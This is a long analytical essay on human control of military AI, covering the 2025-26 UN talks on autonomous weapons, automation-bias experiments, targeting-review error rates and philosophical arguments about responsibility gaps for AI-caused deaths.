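The account is harder to turn into a rule. Tracking comes in degrees, and the account sets no minimum. People in the same chain may also have conflicting reasons. For example, a minister may want a quick victory, a commander may want to protect troops, and a lawyer may want a further check. Someone has to decide whose reasons are "relevant". Still, an inspector could get useful answers by asking which changes in the facts would remove a target from the list, and who in the headquarters knows this.

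### What the rival wordings would permit

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase in its directive on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it explained that the appropriate level could vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the machine's function. It also gave a good reason for talking about judgment instead of control. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still approve its recommended strikes by reflex, without exercising judgment.

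The objection is that judgment does little good without the power to act on it. Hankyoreh21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a Korean report on the talks, describes a distinction that Pakistan proposed in 2025 between human judgment and human control. Human judgment involves assessments such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control is the ability to act on those assessments by starting, changing or stopping an attack. For example, a commander who realises that a drone is heading for a bus, but too late to stop it, has exercised judgment without having control.

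GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' draft of 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it says, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that a weapon can make on its own. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and take measures against automation bias. The draft says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and obliges states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, but it does not require them to publish the results.

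*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders and experts decide before an operation what an autonomous system may do in various circumstances. Devitt calls this an *advance control directive* and compares it to an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt argues that deciding in advance gives commanders and experts time to think carefully, which they will not have when a system acts in milliseconds or when hundreds of drones act at once. They would also rehearse in simulations that slow fast events down to a human pace. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the system's behaviour with the directive.

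Hepworth and colleagues base their version on *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out. They argue that control is too restrictive a standard because an enemy can jam the link between person and machine, and because constant supervision loses the speed that armies want from autonomy. They also argue that people remain responsible for autonomous weapons, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use.

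The comparison with human subordinates is imperfect. Mission command depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues themselves list as a principle that does not apply to machines. A lieutenant can notice that an order no longer serves its purpose, refuse to commit a crime and stand trial for his actions. Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not fully explain unexpected emergent behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. A signed directive identifies who gave the orders, but it does not establish that they controlled an attack they could not have foreseen.

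The differences between the wordings are easiest to see in a concrete case. Suppose a drone with no radio link searches 100 square kilometres for two hours and attacks any radar that matches its target profile.

| Wording | What people would have to do | Would it permit the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks | Understand and be able to influence each attack | Doubtful, unless they know the area well enough to foresee what it will hit |
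| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Exercise whatever judgment the state considers appropriate | Yes, if the state is satisfied with its testing and the decision to launch it |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Foresee the effects and limit targets, time, area and number of attacks | Yes, within those limits |
| Meaningful human command | Set the purpose and limits in advance | Yes, and the drone could choose its own method |

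Advance orders might be more useful for a target list than for a drone. Before the war, a commander could forbid attacking a fixed building on the basis of an old database entry without a fresh check. Staff would then apply a rule written when there was time to think, instead of deciding in a rush whether to take a warning seriously, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

### How the UN talks ended in 2026

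By September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, up from 42 a year earlier. The July draft still required human judgment and control, and weapons whose operation was predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for a treaty but objected that it omitted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

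The experts weakened the draft at their final session, from 31 August to 4 September. According to Hankyoreh21, the final report does not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as "explainability" were unclear, although a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Turkey considered absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Italy argued that traceability and explainability help the people responsible for a weapon find its biases and prevent unintended attacks.

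Several limits also disappeared from the draft, including a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own and a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the available information, but does not require the attacker to be able to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States called the ban redundant because another clause already required compliance with international law. Austria answered that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection. The American argument would be stronger if states agreed on how the general law applied to these weapons, which was one of the questions the experts were supposed to settle.

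Some delegates preferred "control and human judgement" to "human judgement and control". Portugal, Pakistan and others objected because "control" without "human" before it could mean control by a machine. Hankyoreh21 reports that the United States and others had "human control" removed.

The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats removed a provision requiring people to review AI-identified targets before an attack, according to IANS's summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). This deletion matters most for target lists. The summary says the diplomats worked on the text behind closed doors for nearly 15 hours on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, adds that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither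 government responded to its questions.

Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The treaty's review conference was due to decide in November whether to start them. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase the experts had long since replaced in their drafts.

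*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference ended. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority kept offering concessions through Friday night. By 3:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding.

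Løvold describes Russia as the immediate obstacle on the last night, but holds the United States jointly responsible for weakening the proposal during the week. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from both countries. States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. This would avoid the veto, but the resulting treaty would not bind states that refused to join it.

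### Decision-support systems and nuclear weapons

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered software like Lavender or Maven. The experts' report defines an autonomous weapon as one that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. The definition does not seem to apply if a person approves a list of targets and a pilot drops the bomb, even if the person gave the list little thought.

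The boundary is less clear when software supplies targets to an autonomous weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The final version covers components "operating together", which might include networked sensors and analytical software. States might then have to give such software the legal review required for new weapons. Sari doubts that the drafters clearly intended this.

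Talks on other military uses of AI are at an earlier stage. The UN General Assembly has discussed the wider subject separately since 2024, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes these discussions as a new forum on international norms. The meetings are for exchanging views, not drafting a treaty. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 does address decision support. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not binding.

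Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons, though only in political pledges. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither joint statement.

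The American pledge of 2022 is broader than the joint statement with China because it also covers the information a president relies on. A leader could comply with the Chinese-American statement by personally ordering a launch, even if the reason was an AI system's false report of incoming missiles. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, partly because it showed only five and he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was not deciding whether to launch, so a pledge that covered only that decision would not have required a human in his post.

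None of the pledges to keep a person in the loop specifies how anyone could verify compliance or what that person must know. If the person usually accepts the machine's output, such a pledge offers less protection than it seems to.

### Experiments on deference to machines

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which more than 500 people took part in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

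Participants had the final say throughout, but when the robot disagreed with them, they changed their minds in most cases, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 50% after the robot's advice.

The experiment exaggerates some features of a real review. Participants were students and online volunteers, the pictures went by too fast for them to be confident, and they had no other evidence to consult. Someone who is unsure may reasonably defer to an adviser who seems better informed. A targeting analyst can open a file or request a new image, so the result is most relevant to analysts who don't have time to do so.

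*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) had a larger and more varied sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice they believed came from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and descriptions of how well the adviser had performed in tests also affected the results.

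This pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make officers too trusting. But the study compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it does not show how a course would affect them individually. The participants were also members of the public working on an unfamiliar task.

Professional expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least and most experienced groups both classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

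*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial in which 44 doctors were asked to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Doctors who received sound advice from the model scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%. The trial was small, and participants could choose whether to consult the model.

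Direct evidence about soldiers is more limited. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the robots than in teams where machines directed the people. This preference does not show how often the cadets would notice when a machine was wrong.

### How many errors survive a review

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, the error rate Israeli officers reported for Lavender. Suppose also that reviewers approve all 900 correct targets and reject some of the wrong ones.

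| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

If reviewers handled wrong suggestions as well as the most experienced radiologists did, about 55 wrong targets would remain, compared with about 80 if they did as well as the least experienced. Reading a scan is a different task from reviewing a target, so these numbers illustrate the size of the problem and do not predict any army's performance.

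The share of errors that reviewers catch can be misleading without the share of correct targets they reject. If 100 of 1,000 recommended targets were wrong, a reviewer who tossed a coin would catch about 50 of the errors but also reject about 450 of the 900 correct targets. About one in ten of the approved targets would still be wrong, the same proportion as before the review. To show that a review works, an army would have to show that its reviewers can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

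A faster tempo makes the result worse in two ways. If the software recommends 2,000 targets instead of 1,000 and the error rate stays the same, there are 200 errors instead of 100. If the extra work also reduces the share that reviewers catch from 50% to 30%, 140 wrong targets get through instead of 50, even though a person still approves each one.

### Training, second reviewers and limits on tempo

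Defenders of human review can reply that these failures are reasons to improve it, usually through training. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested people on simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Training on automation bias reduced how often they followed a wrong instruction, but not how often they overlooked a problem because the aid had not mentioned it. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old data made the second kind of mistake, so training them to question the software's recommendations might not have helped.

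The same study compared individuals with two-person crews and found that the crews made as many errors of both kinds. A second reviewer may assume that the first has done the work, or may look at the same screen and find the same false label convincing. Suppose there are 100 errors and the first reviewer catches half of them. If the second reviewer works independently and also catches half, 25 remain. If the second, reassured by the first, catches a fifth of what is left, 40 remain. An army would gain more from a second reviewer if it gave that person different sources and didn't reveal what the software or the first reviewer had concluded.

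Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer can also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that measures of this kind made people less likely to accept wrong advice, although people liked them less. This does not fully solve the problem, since Holbrook's participants had also answered before the robot spoke. A stronger rule would require reviewers who change their minds to name the evidence, other than the machine's opinion, that persuaded them.

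Armies could test whether human reviewers catch bad recommendations. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to the X-rays their staff examine, and record how many the staff notice. A targeting headquarters could do the same with false recommendations, as long as a separate office reliably removed them before anyone could act on them. Commanders would then know their reviewers' detection rate and could see whether it fell when the workload rose.

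Holding reviewers to account may itself improve their judgment. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the others. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control. The experiment suggests that meaningful control also depends partly on accountability, because people check more carefully when they expect someone to question them. The effect depended on what participants had to justify, so an officer who answers only for the number of targets produced would have no such incentive to check carefully.

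Careful review also takes time, and a second reviewer doubles the work. When the enemy is moving, a long review may let the target escape or endanger troops, and a commander could reasonably accept a shorter one. For fixed targets, the simplest safeguard is to approve no more targets than the staff can properly check. The commander who decides how many targets the headquarters must deliver each day has to set that limit, because the reviewers cannot.

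## The argument that no one can fairly be blamed

Even if a headquarters approves only as many targets as its staff can check, it could still bomb the wrong house because of an error nobody foresaw. The victims' relatives would want to know whom to blame. A *responsibility gap* exists when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody deserves to be blamed. Some philosophers think AI will make such gaps common in war, and this is the basis of an influential argument that armies should not use certain weapons at all. The argument is about moral blame, not legal liability, which has its own rules and can exist without moral fault.

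### The argument step by step

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), which begins with the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it on those terms takes over control and responsibility. The owner of a candle is responsible if it burns the house down in proper use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. People are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

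Machines that learn upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that changes its gait to save its battery, discovers galloping and runs into a child. The parents switched it on but had no reason to expect it to gallop, and the manufacturer never programmed it to. Matthias sees a similar problem with neural networks in general, because their makers can only infer what a network has learned by testing it. Programs that keep learning while in use are even harder to predict, because they improve by making mistakes. He thinks statistics do not solve the problem, because even if nearly all lifts in a city run well, a particular lift may not.

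Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that detects that soldiers have laid down their weapons and deliberately bombs them anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when the aircraft does it.

The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns can make choices they never intended. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander cannot fairly be blamed either, because the order influenced the aircraft but did not determine what it attacked. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because punishment requires suffering, and a grieving relative would not accept friction in unoiled gears as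 suffering. A machine that could really suffer would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

Sparrow also argues that someone has to be responsible, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He adds that the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were, and that courts could not prosecute war crimes without a responsible person. He accepts that accidents happen, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

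Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous machine can neither control nor foresee its particular attacks.
3. The commander who sends it into battle cannot do so either.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot deserve blame.
5. When the machine wrongly kills someone, there may therefore be nobody who deserves blame.
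6. A just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Matthias argues only that the responsibility gap exists. He thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines and must change its moral practice and laws instead.

### When the machine only advises

Much military AI recommends targets to people who then decide. This affects some steps of the argument more than others.

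| Claim | If the weapon chooses the target | If software advises and an officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers lack control and foresight | Plausible for a machine that learns | Equally plausible, and they also do not control whether anyone follows the advice |
| The commander lacks control | Plausible after launch | False if the officer has the time and power to refuse |
| The commander lacks foresight | Depends on testing and on the area of operation | Depends on testing and on what the officer can check |
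| The machine is not a moral agent | True | True |
| Someone must be responsible for the deaths | Unchanged | Unchanged |

*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, points out that many armed forces are combining people and machines instead of replacing one with the other. It warns that comparing human soldiers with autonomous weapons, as if they were separate kinds of fighter, can lead people to misplace responsibility.

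Sparrow anticipated that a version of his problem would remain even when a human approves the attack. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar data and displays other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the icon to make that decision. If the icon is wrong, the pilot may have had no real chance of avoiding the mistake, despite being able to hold fire.

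An officer with 20 seconds to review a name from Lavender is in a similar position, but the speed of air combat limits the pilot's time, whereas in Gaza superiors reportedly chose to authorise such short reviews. Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert verify every output because his example is a cancer-detection system for places that have no expert, but the Israeli army had analysts. If they lacked control because their superiors gave them too little time, the superiors are the obvious people to blame.

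Sparrow's argument also may not apply to today's target software. He concedes that using a weapon whose autonomy amounts only to unpredictability is like firing long-range artillery, and that the commander remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His case for excusing the commander concerns machines that choose targets for reasons of their own. Lavender ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and the army decided what to do with the ranking, so by Sparrow's reasoning the commanders who used it were responsible. Matthias's point about foresight is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the machine having reasons.

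### Blame for taking a risk

The comparison with artillery suggests a more general reply, that commanders control a risk even when they do not control the result. On one definition, commanders control an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations where they gave the order, and would not occur if they did not give it. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, since in slightly different circumstances it would have attacked another truck or none. But the commander does control whether the people in that region are at risk of attack by the drone.

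This is often enough for responsibility. Suppose a murderer uses a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse him on the grounds that he did not control which one died. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. If the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to an injured climber and a ranger dies, she has to answer for her decision, although she deserves no blame if the risk was reasonable.

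Sparrow's main comparison can be used against him in the same way. He likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that when children kill in war, the adults who armed them and led them into battle are clearly responsible, since entrusting a lethal task to someone not competent to perform it is itself a fault.

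The reply works well for Lavender, because the army had reportedly measured an error rate of about one in ten before it let officers adopt the lists. It works less well when commanders are misinformed about the risk. Suppose testers report an error rate of 1%, but the real rate is 10% because the test data came from a different country. The commander controlled the decision to use the system but did not know the real risk. The testers may be at fault, unless they too had good reason to trust the data.

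The reply also shifts the commander's responsibility from the death to the decision to take an unreasonable risk. That decision is a fault whether or not anyone dies, so blaming him for it may not satisfy a relative who wants someone to be guilty of this particular death. But an inquiry can establish what the commander knew about the risk and why he accepted it, even if nobody can explain why the machine selected that house.

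### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept that AI weapons could cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, and argue that this can be tolerable. They start with the example of a bridge collapse. A driver who caused it by ignoring the weight limit is responsible, as is a builder who caused it by putting too much sand in the concrete. But if the bridge met a reasonable standard and fell in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

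They call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*. For some products, one failure does not show whether the product met it. If a malaria drug may acceptably cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a regulator has to look at the whole population of users to tell whether the drug stays within that limit. The company may owe a patient who hallucinates compensation even though it did nothing wrong by selling the drug. An autonomous weapon's tolerance level might similarly allow it to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants.

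One objection is that patients choose to take the drug and benefit from it, while civilians in a war zone do not choose the weapon. Simpson and Müller answer with an example in which each of 20 million people has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 by raising the risk for a million people to one in 100,000, which is unfair to them. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody worse off. They think autonomous weapons could be like the second policy, removing the danger to the attacker's soldiers and reducing it for civilians on the other side.

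This leads to two conditions. Civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as technology allows.

Greater accuracy is not enough to meet the first condition, which concerns the total risk to civilians. Suppose analysts working by hand would produce 100 targets, of which 20% are wrong, while software produces 1,000, of which 10% are wrong. The software has half the error rate but leads to 100 mistaken attacks instead of 20. The Israeli army has not published an error rate for its human analysts, and it began producing far more targets, so outsiders have no good reason to believe that the first condition held in Gaza.

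Simpson and Müller also think governments have a duty to set the tolerance level, test the weapons and license them, and are to blame for wrongful deaths that proper regulation would have prevented. This duty matters to their defence of blameless deaths, because a builder whose bridge falls has a good excuse if he followed an independent inspector's standard, while an army that secretly sets its own acceptable error rate has a much weaker one.

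### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that if nobody would otherwise be responsible for what autonomous weapons do, a person of high military or political rank could volunteer to be. That person would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the weapons do in exchange for the prestige of the office. They admit that holding somebody responsible for harm they did not cause resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed consent makes it fair. They do not endorse using the weapons, and claim only that a state that does use them need not leave responsibility unassigned.

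Some philosophers describe a related idea as a *moral gambit*. People who design, develop or deploy an unpredictable weapon hope that it will do nothing terrible, but accept that if it does, the outcome will count against their moral character. Responsibility then falls on people who helped create the risk, so it is less artificial than when a minister who had no role in the decision accepts it by signature.

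Consent can settle who must appear before an inquiry, pay compensation or resign, but it is less clear that it can make someone deserve blame. A mother's agreement to go to prison for whatever her son did would not make her guilty of his crimes. Informed consent is also hard to give when, by assumption, nobody can predict what the machine will do. And superiors might press a junior officer to consent.

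Accepting responsibility may also have no consequences. The Defense Department accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and punished no one. A blank cheque would therefore need to state the consequences in advance and name someone with the power to impose them. Officials who expected to lose their posts over a mistake would then have a strong reason to ask, before any harm occurred, how the system had performed in tests.

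### Four gaps with different remedies

The replies so far treat the gap as a single problem, but people who ask who is responsible may want different things. Some philosophers distinguish four gaps. The table gives examples of remedies that might help with each.

| Gap | What is missing | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Clear duties, with the time and means to perform them |
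| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in it | Training and understandable systems |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain the decision to citizens | Records, inquiries and disclosure |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Assigned roles and incentives to be careful |

The Minab strike shows why it helps to separate the culpability gap from the public accountability gap. Investigators may already have identified people who deserve blame, in which case there is no culpability gap, but the public accountability gap remains as long as the Pentagon withholds their report. Publishing the report would help citizens understand the strike even if it found nobody personally at fault.

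Separating the four gaps prevents the common mistake of offering a remedy for one as if it dealt with all of them. For example, an army that publishes every decision may still have nobody whose job is to keep its target database up to date. Separating the gaps does not close any of them, however, and a family that wants punishment might regard a well-written public report as a poor substitute.

### Armies and states as moral agents

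Each person involved in the Minab strike might have a partial excuse, but the armed forces as a whole had the information they needed, so it is natural to blame the institution.

Toni Erskine, who co-wrote the introduction to the studies of AI and decisions to go to war, argues that states and armed forces can be moral agents in their own right because they can deliberate through established procedures, act on the result and remain the same body as their members come and go. They can therefore have duties that no individual could perform alone, such as keeping thousands of target files accurate for decades. She denies that existing machines are moral agents, however capable. According to Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Erskine believes that leaders who treat an algorithm's output as authoritative are abdicating their responsibility rather than delegating it.

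A sceptic could object that an army cannot feel guilt or suffer, so Sparrow's reason for excusing machines should excuse armies too. Champagne and Tonkens provide an answer when they discuss companies. A fine punishes a company by harming the interests of its members, whereas a machine has no members to feel the loss. An army can also admit fault, compensate victims and change its rules. But the people who pay may not be the ones who did wrong. If a state pays compensation, the money comes from taxpayers, many of whom may have opposed the war.

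The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht uses the term *proxy responsibility* for when someone takes responsibility for the decisions of an agent that cannot bear it. For a model that warns of an enemy attack, a government could name which offices answer for the data and for testing, and which minister answers to parliament. Attaching these roles to offices would keep them in place when officials leave.

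Filler makes the boldest claim about institutions, that any accountability gap in the use of AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not from the technology. He compares a commander who uses AI to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because a captain is supposed to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. Filler also warns that AI can be a "moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as technically authorised instead of as their own decision.

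The comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one Filler draws. Institutions can make sure that someone always answers for a death, but they cannot make anyone guilty of it by regulation. A navy can require that captains lose their posts after a serious collision, and an army could adopt the same rule for AI. But if a captain trained her crew well and the rudder broke because of an undetectable flaw, removing her might keep up standards even though she did nothing wrong.

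Blaming an institution can also excuse the individuals in it. One official blamed the delay over the Minab report on years of layered failures. That may be right, but it does not identify who bypassed the warnings about old data. A finding that "the system failed" should lead to the question of who had the authority and knowledge to change it.

Blaming individuals can protect institutions just as effectively. Devitt (2022) draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from *systemic* civilian deaths, which result from an army's rules, procedures and training. Armies tend to treat systemic deaths as accidents, or to blame a few "bad apples" when the harm is too great to ignore. If a rule allows officers to approve targets after 20 seconds, punishing one officer for a mistake will not prevent the next mistake.

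### Operators who absorb the blame

Devitt is particularly concerned about "cooked apples", her term for capable people whom armies put in situations where they cannot act well. She argues that people can be fairly blamed only if they know the situation they are deciding about, are able to intervene and are free to make their own decision. If others misinformed them, they are not to blame unless they prevented themselves from learning the truth. She expects society to punish operators anyway, because people want someone to be accountable. Such an operator is also called a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

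*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) gives an example from civil aviation. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, some people blamed humans for failing to respond properly to a technical failure that nobody had prepared them for.

Devitt's conditions do not excuse every operator. An Israeli officer who knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and who could reject a name, had some of the knowledge and freedom that blame requires. A superior who knew the same error rate, set the pace of work and lowered the threshold had considerably more of both. The superior therefore deserves more blame, but an inquiry that examines only the final approval is likely to miss this difference.

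Holland Michel proposes the term *accountability surface* for the extent to which an army actually holds people accountable for the harm they cause. He adapts it from "attack surface", the computer security term for how open a system is to hackers. A human in the loop does not guarantee a large accountability surface, since that person may be unable to detect the machine's errors. An early error can also pass through a chain of decisions. For example, a faulty detection leads analysts to overrate a building's military value, which leads planners to assign aircraft to it, and each person has a reason to trust the one before.

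Holland Michel wants armies to ask separately how a technology affects harm and how it affects accountability, because it can make harm rarer while weakening accountability. For every new tool, he recommends listing the ways the system and its users could fail and deciding beforehand who would answer for each failure. He also points out that military accountability was poor before AI, so restoring the old standard would not be enough.

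### What a perfect explanation would repair

If every recommendation came with a complete and true account of how the model reached it, in terms an officer could understand, this would mainly weaken the claim that nobody could have foreseen the error. For example, testers who learned that a model treats frequent changes of phone as suspicious could predict that it would flag displaced people who keep borrowing phones.

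For an error like this, the explanation would remove the excuse of ignorance. An officer who knew about the weakness and skipped an easy check would be culpable, though one who could not have known about it might not be. Better explanations could therefore narrow the culpability gap by making more people culpable.

The explanation would only partly improve the officer's foresight, since the data could still be out of date, as they were at Minab. It also would not give the officer control. An officer with 20 seconds could not act on it, and one who saw that the threshold was too low might have no authority to raise it.

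It also would not give the relatives what Sparrow says they are owed. If they were told "He scored highly because of his contacts," they would learn what caused the recommendation, but not who decided to bomb him at home at night or why that person thought his death was worth the deaths of his children.

Explanations also don't settle who should do what. An officer may understand that a score is based on one phone and still not know whether checking the phone was his job, the analyst's, or that of the team that combined the data.

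## Military decision making as a complex adaptive system

A complete account of the software would not settle whether an officer, an analyst or a data team should have checked a phone, because that depends on how they work together. Some researchers therefore study the whole organisation, people and machines included, as a *complex adaptive system*. Such a system has many parts that adjust their behaviour in response to one another, and it can produce results that nobody intended. In heavy traffic, for example, one driver brakes, the driver behind brakes harder, and a kilometre back the cars stand still. If navigation apps then send everyone down a side road, that jams too. Inspecting each car's engine would not explain these jams, because they come from how the drivers and apps respond to one another.

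A targeting headquarters could behave in a similar way. Suppose new software finds targets faster, so commanders ask for more each day. Analysts have less time for each target and reject fewer. The developers treat approved targets as correct when they retrain the model, which then gives similar targets higher scores. The analysts see the higher scores and check even less. Each person's reaction to the others is understandable, but the force now checks its targets less carefully than anyone decided it should. Engineers call this kind of loop *feedback* because the effects of a change return to strengthen or weaken it.

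In *A Complex-Systems View on Military Decision Making* (2024), Osonde Osoba argues that military institutions are complex adaptive systems undergoing a massive shock as they adjust to AI. People and machines think differently, which can improve decisions but also gives an enemy new ways to plant false information. Useful specialisation also brings *deskilling*, the loss of abilities that people stop using. Osoba also argues that technical explanations of opaque algorithms will not solve the problem of accountability. Erskine's collection of policy briefs, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), includes a summary of the article.

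The last claim is easier to accept because governments already rely on advisers whose brains nobody can inspect. An intelligence chief may sincerely give a minister reasons that leave out what swayed the chief's judgment. Written records, rival agencies and the power to dismiss the chief protect the minister. The claim about deskilling depends more on which skill disappears. An army loses little if its analysts forget how to measure a runway by hand, but if they forget how to recognise a bad recommendation, nobody is left to check the software.

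### Three kinds of complexity

Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, ask what AI would add to decisions to resort to force. They knew of no AI system that advises leaders directly on going to war, so they imagined one. Its warning models monitor sensors for missile launches, gunfire and unusual traffic, while other models search intelligence reports, news and transcripts for anomalies. The results go into a threat analysis, which goes to both the leader and planning models that recommend a military response.

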